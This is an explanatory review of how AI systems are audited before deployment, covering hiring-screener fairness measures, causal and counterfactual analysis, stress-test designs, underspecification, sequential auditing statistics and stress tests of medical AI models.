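# Stress tests, counterfactual evaluation and causal analysis in auditing AI systems before deployment

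## What an audit before deployment tries to find out

Auditing an AI system before deployment means checking it against stated requirements before anyone relies on its output. This matters most where the system is used to sort people, for example to choose who gets an interview, a hospital bed or a benefit payment. Auditors have three methods. In a stress test, they run the system on inputs chosen to check a requirement that ordinary accuracy testing doesn't cover. In a counterfactual evaluation, they ask what would have happened if one fact had been different. In a causal analysis, they work out which factors cause a difference or an error.

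Hiring provides an example of all three. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built a screener to see how one might be audited, and describe the work in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave each résumé and interview transcript, along with the job requirements, to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. The model summarized each candidate in prose, then gave ratings from 1 to 5, including an overall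 hiring recommendation.

Suppose the district wanted to use this screener. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the district used no algorithm at the time. An auditor would want to know whether the ratings remain reliable on harder or different cases, such as a candidate who sends only a résumé. The auditor would also want to know whether the model would have rated a particular woman differently if her application had carried a man's name and, if women as a group get more 5s than men, what produces the difference.

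### What counts as an audit

Broadly defined, an audit is a planned, documented examination of a system against stated requirements, by its maker or by outsiders. Many writers require more. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes independence part of the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word for a systematic process in which a qualified party provides assurance that claims are accurate or standards are met, and uses "assessment" for anything looser, including informal work. According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, an audit must analyze performance and also hold the audited organization accountable for the results. In practice, work called an audit often lacks independent oversight, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the field.

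These disputes about who conducts the audit and what consequences it has don't affect the measurements, which depend on the requirement. "The screener must be fair" is too vague to test. Two testable requirements are "the screener must select women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men" and "the rating must not change when only the name changes". A system can meet either of these and fail the other.

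### Bias, error and a score of 90 percent

An error is a wrong output about a case. The screener makes one when it rejects someone who could do the job or selects someone who could not. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups, when the system's legitimate purpose does not justify that difference. The groups here differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex based on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A screener that tossed a coin for each applicant would make many errors without bias between groups, while one that makes few errors can still make most of them at one group's expense.

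Developers usually report accuracy on a held-out test. They set aside part of their data, train the system on the rest, and count how often it is right on the part it has not seen. The table below shows invented results for two screeners, each tested on the same 100 applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B. "Suitable" means the applicant could actually do the job.

| Screener | Group | Suitable, selected | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, selected | Unsuitable, rejected |
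|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | A | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Tool 1 | B | 36 | 4 | 6 | 54 |
| Tool 2 | A | 60 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Tool 2 | B | 28 | 12 | 0 | 60 |

Both tools get 180 of 200 applicants right, so both score 90 percent. Other measures pull them apart:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects. Tool 1 selects 58 percent of Group A and 42 percent of Group B. Tool 2 selects 68 percent and 28 percent.
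- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects anyway. For Tool 1 it is 4 out of 40 in Group A and 6 out of 60 in Group B, which is 10 percent in both. For Tool 2 it is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent, in Group A and zero in Group B.
- The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For Group B it is 42/58, or 0.72, with Tool 1 and 28/68, or 0.41, with Tool 2.

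Tool 2 wrongly rejects twelve suitable people, all of them from Group B, and every unsuitable person it lets through is from Group A. None of that is visible in the 90 percent. (In hiring, a false positive is a piece of luck for the applicant. Where a positive result means a fraud investigation, it is the harm itself.)

The table also assumes that auditors know who is really suitable, which they rarely do. Gaebler and colleagues explain that conventional screening software is trained to predict the ratings people gave to past applications. Accuracy then means agreement with those raters. If the raters marked one group down, a tool that does the same counts as accurate. A language model can rate applicants without any such training data, so there may be no held-out ratings to test it against. Gaebler and colleagues did not try to establish how well the ratings in their study tracked qualifications,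 but they looked through the results informally and found that the top-rated candidates generally had more experience and gave more polished answers.

A held-out test is also limited because its cases come from the same source as the training data. Models that tie on such a test can behave differently on cases from other sources, which researchers call underspecification. Gaebler and colleagues checked whether the group differences they had found with GPT-3.5 persisted when they changed the inputs. They reworded the instructions, dropped the interviews, and replaced the Texas district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The differences persisted each time, but these checks don't establish whether the ratings were any good.

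### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, which remain in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Both tools in the table have impact ratios below 0.8.

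The threshold prompts scrutiny, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. The exception for small numbers makes sense because a single decision can change the result. If an employer selects four of five men and three of five women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would bring it to 1.

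The guideline may soon change. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines on selection, with final action projected for November 2026 and the rescission taking effect in January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, would not change. Under Title VII, once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

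A more basic problem with the ratio as a measure of bias is that a screener that makes no mistakes can fail. In the invented table, 60 of the 100 applicants in Group A and 40 of the 100 in Group B are suitable. A screener that selected exactly those people would have an impact ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, and would fail. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) makes this objection to any rule that demands equal selection rates, because such a rule excludes the perfect predictor when the groups differ in the true outcome.

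Switching to another measure does not remove the conflict. Tool 1 has the same error rates in both groups, rejecting 10 percent of suitable people and selecting 10 percent of unsuitable people. Yet 93 percent of the people it selects from Group A are suitable, compared with 86 percent of those from Group B. Tang and colleagues cite proofs by two teams that no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally reliable decisions can hold together, except in special cases. An auditor therefore has to say which requirement applies before calculating the results, or the choice of measure will determine the audit's conclusion.

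Even the direction of a gap between groups can depend on a choice that seems minor. Gaebler and colleagues had ratings from 1 to 5 and needed to decide which ones counted as "selected". When only a 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants, and women at higher rates than men, though the sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely. When a 4 was enough, White applicants had the higher rate, and the rates for men and women were nearly equal. When a 3 was enough, there was almost no gap of either kind.

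### Why a gap does not show its cause

Gaebler and colleagues could not tell from those ratios whether the model favored some groups or the groups differed in their qualifications. More data of the same sort would have made the ratios more precise but would not have answered the question.

A second invented example shows why. One hundred men and 100 women apply for a job. Eighty of the men have a long unbroken work record, but only 20 of the women do. One screening rule uses only the applicant's name and selects 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Another uses only the work record and selects 70 percent of applicants with a long record and 20 percent of the rest. The second rule therefore selects 60 men (56 with long records and 4 without) and 30 women (14 with long records and 16 without). Its selection rates for men and for women are the same as the first rule's, so both rules have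 an impact ratio of 0.5.

A causal graph shows where the rules differ. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. This one has three variables:

- sex → experience
- experience → recommendation
- sex → recommendation

Under the name-only rule, the whole gap comes through the direct arrow from sex to the recommendation, while under the experience-only rule there is no such arrow and the gap comes through experience. An auditor could tell the two rules apart in this example by comparing men and women with the same experience. But real applications contain hundreds of details that could link sex to the recommendation as experience does here, and the auditor will not have a column of data for each.

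Experience is a proxy here, meaning an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Colleges and postcodes are other common examples. Deleting the protected attribute is a weak remedy because its proxies remain. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the applications, the impact ratios changed relatively little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. The researchers point out that a past job may be one that mostly women do, and that a way of speaking can suggest a person's race.

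Whether a gap caused by differences in experience is acceptable depends on whether the job needs a long, unbroken work record, which the graph does not settle. Burrows says that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A school, for example, might have good reason to want years of classroom experience but little reason to penalize a two-year break.

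### Three kinds of question

The same graph separates three kinds of question that people tend to run together. Take the name-only rule again, the one that ignores experience.

An audit can ask which traits are associated with selection. Of the 100 applicants with a long record, 80 are men and 20 are women, so the rule selects 48 men and 6 women, or 54 percent. Of the 100 with a short record, it selects 12 men and 24 women, or 36 percent. Applicants with more experience are selected more often, and an analyst who had only these two percentages might well conclude that the tool rewards experience.

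Suppose the auditor tests whether experience affects selection by rewriting all 200 applications to show a long record. The rule still selects 60 men and 30 women, 45 percent of the total. Rewriting them all to show a short record gives 45 percent again, so experience has no effect. It only seemed to matter because men more often had long records and the rule favored men. Statisticians call sex a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. Tang and colleagues use the standard notation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. P(selected | long record) is the share selected among people who already have a long record, here 0.54. P(selected | do(long record)) is the share that would be selected if we gave everyone a long record, here 0.45.

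An auditor can't tell from either percentage what would have happened to this same case. The same change can alter the outcome for one applicant and not for another. For example, a different screener might give two points for each year of experience, add points for everything else in the file, and select applicants who score at least 10. An applicant with three years of experience scores 9, of which 6 points come from experience and 3 from the rest of her file. With four years she would have scored 11 and been selected. Another applicant with three years scores 7, so the rest of his file is worth 1 point, and with a fourth year he would have scored 9 and still not been selected.

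The calculation follows a procedure that Tang and colleagues take from Pearl. It uses what happened to infer the unseen background of the case, changes the one fact, and works out the result with the background held fixed. This requires the equation as well as the arrows in the causal diagram, and Tang and colleagues call full knowledge of the equations "a rather strong assumption". An auditor studying a screener's own behavior can often avoid the assumption by editing the application and running the screener again, but there is no way to rerun an applicant's life with one fact changed.

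### Two meanings of "counterfactual evaluation"

The phrase "counterfactual evaluation" has two uses, and confusing them leads to the wrong test. Suppose the screener rejects an applicant named Maria.

One counterfactual question is how a tool's output would change if a fact about the person were different. For example, would the screener have selected Maria if her application had carried a man's name? The auditor can find out by submitting the altered application. Gaebler and colleagues did this on a large scale, making eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Across the eight language models they tested, female candidates received moderately higher ratings than male ones, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally received moderately higher ratings than White ones. The models date from 2024, and other studies from the same period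 found gaps in the opposite direction. The method can also miss discrimination, because a tool that deleted names before rating anyone would pass even if it penalized people through proxies for race or sex.

The other use changes the decision made about the person, for example by asking whether Maria would have taught well if the district had hired her. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, one if the district hires her and one if it does not, and the district sees only one of them. Resubmitting Maria's file cannot reveal the other, because it is an event in the world. The auditor has to estimate it from other people's outcomes, using assumptions about how those people resemble Maria.

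A tool can do well on one test and badly on the other. The coin-tossing screener's result is unrelated to both Maria's name and her ability to teach. A screener that identifies good teachers well overall may still take half a point off because of an applicant's name.

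## Three kinds of stress test and why ordinary testing misses failures

Every evaluation of an AI system checks a claim about how the system will behave. For a held-out test, the claim is that average accuracy will stay about the same on new cases from the source that supplied the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a claim a contract. They took the term from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that to trust an AI model is to believe it will keep to some contract. Jacovi and Miller's group also argue that people should state the contract openly, and that it holds only in a context. For example, a model may classify medical samples well only when they resemble its training data.

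According to D'Amour and colleagues, a stress test must use inputs that could prove a contract false. For example, one contract for the résumé screener could be "the rating stays the same when the résumé contains a typing error", which an afternoon of testing could refute.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three stress test designs. They write a test case as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the right answer. P is the distribution the training cases came from, and D′ is the test set.

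A stratified test compares performance across subgroups. The auditor picks a feature A, splits the test set into parts D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a}, and calculates the same measure in each part. For a program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, A might be the patient's skin type.

A shifted test measures average performance on a changed distribution, P′ ≠ P. The auditor can make P′ by applying a transformation T to every input and keeping the right answers, which gives pairs (T(x), y). ImageNet-C, a standard test for image classifiers, adds artificial snow, blur or pixelation to photographs. The auditor can also collect new cases differently, for instance with another type of camera.

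In a contrastive test, the auditor makes several versions of each input, which form a matched set zᵢ = (T₁(xᵢ), T₂(xᵢ), …), and compares the outputs within each set. For example, swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline should not change whether a program classifies the complaint as negative.

Shifted and contrastive tests can give different results on the same altered inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs of skin lesions right. The auditor rotates every photograph, and the classifier again gets 80 right. A shifted test, which measures average performance, finds no change. But the classifier may now be wrong about ten lesions it had right before, and right about ten it had wrong. A contrastive test compares each photograph with its rotated copy, so it would find these 20 changed answers.

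In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) found instability of this kind in classifiers that matched dermatologists on standard benchmarks. They rotated and flipped photographs and adjusted the brightness and contrast, which changed the answer for 16 of the 101 lesions in a set from a veterans' medical center. Without editing, 24 of the 79 lesions photographed more than once got different answers depending on the photograph. The researchers had trained the classifiers on rotated and brightened images, so training on a kind of variation does not remove the need to test for it.

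In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into CheckList, a method and free toolkit for testing language software. The user lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a batch of easy cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, and a directional test makes a change that should push the output a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Invariance and directional tests are contrastive and don't require anyone to know the right answers, which makes them useful for systems like the résumé screener.

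In 2019, commercial programs that labeled text as positive or negative often failed on easy cases. Google's program failed on 54 percent of sentences such as "The food is not poor", and Amazon's failed on 29 percent. BERT, a research model, was 91.5 percent accurate on held-out sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 85 percent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Its good held-out score had concealed frequent failure on one common form of negation. These programs are seven years old, and their failure rates are not evidence of how current ones perform.

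### Many models, one score

Held-out tests miss such failures partly because of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues use F* to denote the set of models that a training procedure could return with about the same held-out score. If some of these models behave well on new kinds of cases and others behave badly, a procedure that selects models only by held-out score may return either kind.

They illustrate this with a simple epidemic forecast. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. The growth rate is 0.25 a day if β is 0.5 and D is 4, but also if β is 0.3 and D is 20. Both versions therefore fit the early data, but their forecasts differ. Each patient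 initially infects an average of β × D people, which is 2 in the first version and 6 in the second. Infections then peak at about 15 percent of the population in the first version and 53 percent in the second. The forecast depends on the value of D at which the software happened to start its search.

A neural network has millions of unknowns instead of two. To find out how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates random starting values. They confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests on them all. Across 50 copies of a standard photograph classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

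The medical imaging results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on 287 photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the 3,712 photographs in the ordinary test. If the true spread were equal, a difference that large would arise less than 1 percent of the time. Ten copies of a network that diagnoses skin conditions also varied in accuracy when tested on patients of a single skin type. For one skin type, with 798 images, the spread was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). For the other three skin types tested, chance could explain the spread. One result at p = 0.03 out of four is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

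The language experiment was larger, with 100 models. The researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeated this for many occupations, and checked how closely the differences followed the actual share of women in each job. On the ordinary test, the models' scores correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation with the job statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, and the ordinary score only weakly predicted which ones (a rank correlation of 0.21). On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the models varied about as much as earlier researchers had found across entirely different types of model.

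To stress-test a model on health records, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. There were three network designs, with five seeds for each. Doctors order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's kidney function, and routines differ between hospitals. The stress test shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours and then also deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the ordinary test, but on the altered records their scores fell and spread apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed both changed many of their alerts, but mostly different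 ones. Kidney function itself varies somewhat over the day, as the researchers acknowledge, so even a perfect model might have reacted a little.

A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on identical data, the auditor has to run the test again.

Underspecification also lets a developer select for good behavior without giving up accuracy, provided F* contains well-behaved models. In a preliminary trial, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the kidney model's training data, and its held-out score didn't change. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models predicting ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment, using the records of 85,432 patients. The researchers asked clinicians which inputs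 should move the prediction in only one direction. For example, a more advanced cancer stage should never raise a patient's predicted survival, all else being equal. Models with good held-out performance violated that rule. When the researchers built the clinicians' rules into the training, the models satisfied them and performed just as well.

### Failures that come from misleading training data

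Retraining doesn't help when the data reward the wrong behavior. Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious lesion with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier that European regulators had approved as a medical device. They photographed each of 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the ink out. Of the 107 harmless moles, the classifier flagged 17 as melanoma without ink, 58 with ink and 3 after cropping.

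D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, which they call structural. The ink records a doctor's judgment, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate model on held-out images from the same clinics therefore has to use the ink. In practice, the classifier would receive the photograph before any doctor had made a judgment, so there would be no ink. Avoiding the shortcut may lower held-out accuracy, whereas with underspecification the training procedure could have avoided it without losing accuracy.

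An auditor can tell a structural failure from underspecification by retraining the model with several seeds. If every copy fails in the same way, the data are the likely cause and the developer needs different data. If only some copies fail, the training procedure is underspecified. Winkler and colleagues tested one network and said only that a surplus of ink in the melanoma images "may have" caused its behavior. There is a good argument, based on what ink means, for calling this failure structural, but nobody in either study retrained the classifier to check.

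### One test, from requirement to pass mark

Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Patients with high scores will get home visits and early follow-up. About 5 percent of the hospital's patients are uninsured, and managers worry that the model will score them too low.

The auditor must first choose a measure. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recommends the missed-case rate for this kind of decision, because a missed patient goes home without help while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. The contract could then read: "Among patients who will be readmitted, the model's missed-case rate is at most 5 percentage points higher for the uninsured than for everyone else." Checking this requires a stratified test.

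Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of patients:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁/p₁ + V₂/p₂) / (g − t)²

Here t is the tolerated gap, 0.05, and g is a gap the hospital would badly want to catch, such as 0.15. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of catching a gap of size g. The shares of insured and uninsured patients in the sample are p₁ and p₂. V measures how much the missed-case rate varies in each group and equals r(1 − r)/m, where r is the group's missed-case rate and m is the proportion of its patients who return. We divide by m because patients who never come back can't reveal a missed case.

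If 20 percent of patients return, and the model misses 20 percent of the insured and 35 percent of the uninsured, V₁ is 0.80 and V₂ is 1.14. The first two rows of the table use these values. The third row is for a different aim, explained later with the pass mark.

| Aim | Sample | Patients needed | Uninsured | Uninsured and readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 15-point gap | Random | 18,500 | 930 | 190 |
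| Detect a 15-point gap | Half uninsured | 3,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Show that the gap is under 5 points | Half uninsured | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

With 3,000 patients, the observed gap has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the auditor can declare a breach only when the gap exceeds 5 + 1.96 × 3.6, or roughly 12 points. An observed gap of 11 points would not count as a breach, though it should not reassure a hospital. This rule suits an outside auditor who has to prove that a system is unfair. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer auditing its own system may want to reverse the burden of proof and presume that the gap is too large until the data show otherwise. A hospital that hasn't yet bought the system should do the same. If the model in fact misses 20 percent of both groups, the hospital needs about 10,000 patients, and the system passes only if the observed gap is no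 more than 1.5 points.

If one in 20 patients is uninsured, a hospital has to go through about 100,000 discharges to find 5,000 of them. A hospital that can't do that can pool records with other hospitals, or accept a wider tolerance and record that it did. Either way, it should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

Below a certain size, a subgroup can't produce a statistically significant result. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a four-person group about 6 percent of the time by luck alone, so even rejecting all four isn't significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps this limit for different group sizes and rejection rates. Standard formulas also become unreliable in small groups. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive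 multiplicity* (2026), the error rates came closer to their intended values once each subgroup had about 200 patients.

### Failures that nobody thought to test for

The main objection to stress testing is that it finds only the failures its designer had in mind. The hospital's test examines insurance status because somebody worried about it. If the model fails patients who speak little English, the test will not reveal that.

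Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic that checks whether a model relies on proxies, which the user has to identify by column. They used artificial patient records so that they knew the true source of every gap between groups. When the user named the right columns, the diagnostic classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When the researchers named the wrong ones, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and its output showed no sign of a problem. They write that an auditor can get the same clean result because the model is fair, because the test was aimed at the wrong features, or because a subgroup was too small to show anything.

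Fairly simple help can make test designers better at finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. On average, those without guidance tested 3.2 abilities and found 2.2 faults they rated worth investigating. Those given a list of abilities to consider tested 7.5 and found 5.5 such faults, and those who also had templates for generating cases found 6.2. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind a commercial product found faults it hadn't known about, even though it already had its own benchmarks for problems such as negation.

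Even a longer checklist can miss failures. In the language experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, a model's result on one stress test was usually a poor guide to its result on another, so passing ten tests gives little assurance of passing an eleventh. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues write that when commercial programs passed some basic fairness checks, this showed "just that they are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

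Automated search goes somewhat further. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, trained a second model to predict where a forecasting model would make large errors, based on statistics such as the strength of a trend. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, searched for failures in a language-model program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. Their automated auditor had no list of the categories. It used a numerical representation of each query's text to predict where the program would make the most mistakes, chose its next cases from there, and updated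 its predictions after every answer. It tended to sample more from the categories where the program was less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency).

Nobody had to guess in advance that housing, for example, would be the problem area, but people still had to supply the notes and decide what counted as a mistake. A search over one hospital's notes can't find a failure that occurs only in another's.

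### Searching until something turns up

An auditor who tests enough subgroups will find an apparent failure even in a good system. With 40 independent subgroups and a 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. The number of subgroups grows quickly once auditors combine attributes. Ten attributes with three values each produce 405 two-way groups and 3,240 three-way groups. The statistical toolkit *meval* (2025) handles this problem by letting users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine.

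The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each comparison. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 subgroups, each comparison would need a p-value of 0.00125 or less instead of 0.05. This works if the auditor can count the comparisons. An adaptive auditor chooses each case after seeing the last result and stops when satisfied, so there is no fixed number to divide by. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as the data come in is certain to reject a sound model eventually.

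Their solution treats the audit as a series of bets. The claim under test, which they call the model's null hypothesis, is that the system reaches a target accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least, say, 5 percent of cases. If the target is 85 percent, the auditor might start with $1, pick a subgroup where the system looks weak, and bet that accuracy there is only 60 percent. The auditor then draws random cases from that subgroup. Each wrong answer from the system multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the first six results are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, the auditor has about $25.

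If true accuracy is exactly 85 percent, the expected factor is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67, which comes to 1. The bet is fair, and at any higher accuracy the auditor loses on average. Someone who makes only fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So the auditor can switch subgroups at will, check the running total after every case, and declare a failure whenever it reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. In general, the threshold is 1/α, where α is the false-alarm risk the auditor accepts. However, the auditor must choose the subgroup and place the bet before seeing the answer. Because the cases come from suspected weak spots, they can't be used to estimate the system's average accuracy.

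Zhou and colleagues tried this on 448 graduate-level science questions, using simulated answers from a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it. Of the auditors who had to discover it, those that adapted as they went did much better than those that followed a fixed plan.

To pass a system, the auditor needs a second bet, this one against what Zhou and colleagues call the auditor's null hypothesis, which says that this auditor's search will narrow to a failing subgroup within m cases. They prove that no valid test can reject this hypothesis early with any useful power, because the auditor might be about to find something. From case m onward, the auditor bets that the system is meeting the target even where it looks worst. If that bet reaches $20, the system passes.

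How much a pass means depends on the auditor. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows without limit, a pass means that no failing subgroup exists, provided the auditor's strategy would always find one eventually. But real budgets are limited, and in the science-question experiment, auditors with fixed plans frequently passed systems that had the weakness. Those passes were mathematically correct, because the plans had found nothing, but a buyer could easily mistake them for proof that the system was sound. The objection about the designer's imagination therefore still applies, but to the search strategy and the supply of cases instead of a list of tests. It is strongest when no real cases exist yet and the auditor has to write them or generate them with a language model. A pass then covers only the mix of cases the auditor produced.

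## Stress tests of medical AI

Language models do very well on medical exam questions, so medicine is a good place to see what stress tests add to an ordinary score. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research examined six models on six sets of medical questions with images. They ran most of their stress tests on multiple-choice questions from two journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question has a short case description and at least one image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, answered 80.89 percent of the NEJM questions and 86.59 percent of the JAMA questions correctly.

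### Taking the images away

When Gu and colleagues removed the images, GPT-5's score fell to 67.56 percent on NEJM and 82.91 percent on JAMA. The older GPT-4o lost 30 points on NEJM but only 1 on JAMA. Because the same model took both tests, the difference must come partly from the questions. Clinicians who rated both sets for the study judged that a reader could answer most JAMA questions from the text, so answering those questions without the images is not a fault in a model.

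A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody should be able to answer without the image. Often the whole question is "What is the diagnosis?", followed by five options, so guessing would get 20 percent right. GPT-5 got 37.71 percent right without the image, which luck doesn't explain, and 66.28 percent with it. Either the options give the answer away or the questions were in the model's training data, which the researchers think is possible because many are online. In both cases the benchmark overstates how well models read images. The images still helped GPT-5, which answered 50 more questions correctly with them.

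The result also does not show that GPT-5 would offer a diagnosis without the scan in a clinic, because every prompt told the models to reply only with one of the options. GPT-4o often declined to answer anyway, which a hospital would probably consider the best behavior, and received the lowest score, 3.4 percent, for doing so.

### Changing the options and the images

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the answer options. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 66 to 56 without images and rose from 116 to 124 with them. The researchers take the drop as a sign that models rely on the position of an answer, and suggest that the rise may be random variation. But the two changes are about the same size, so random variation could explain both. An auditor would learn more from the number of individual answers that changed than from these totals.

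When all four wrong options were replaced with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20 percent, which is chance level. Its earlier advantage had therefore depended on the original wrong options, which is a fault in the benchmark. With images, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.86 percent. The options were equally easy in both conditions, so the images account for the difference. This is the study's best evidence that GPT-5 uses images, although telling one disease from four unrelated ones takes little skill.

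In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that fits a different option, making a formerly wrong answer right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. The team concludes that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. However, a model that ignored the new images and repeated its old answers would have scored at most 17 percent, because the 83 percent that had been right were now wrong. GPT-5 therefore often based its answers on the new images.

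The researchers acknowledge that a swapped image may also make the question harder, since it may be less clear than the original. In one published example that suggests this, they replaced a picture of a brain malformation with one of an aneurysm, and all five models chose Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. Showing both sets of images to radiologists would reveal how much harder the new ones are.

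Gu and colleagues also average their tests into one robustness score, even though the first two tests penalize opposite faults. A model loses points on the first test if it does worse without images, and on the second if it does well without them. By their formula, GPT-4o is rated more fragile than GPT-5 on the first test, probably because GPT-4o declined to answer.

### The same facts, told the way patients tell them

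Patients' descriptions of illness are rarely as orderly as exam questions. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models the same clinical facts in a plain version and a stressed version. Depending on the test, the stressed version contained irrelevant detail, everyday language, strong emotion, a jumbled timeline, or a conflict between the patient's account and the medical findings. Each kind of stress had 40 pairs, and a sixth set changed the patient's demographic details.

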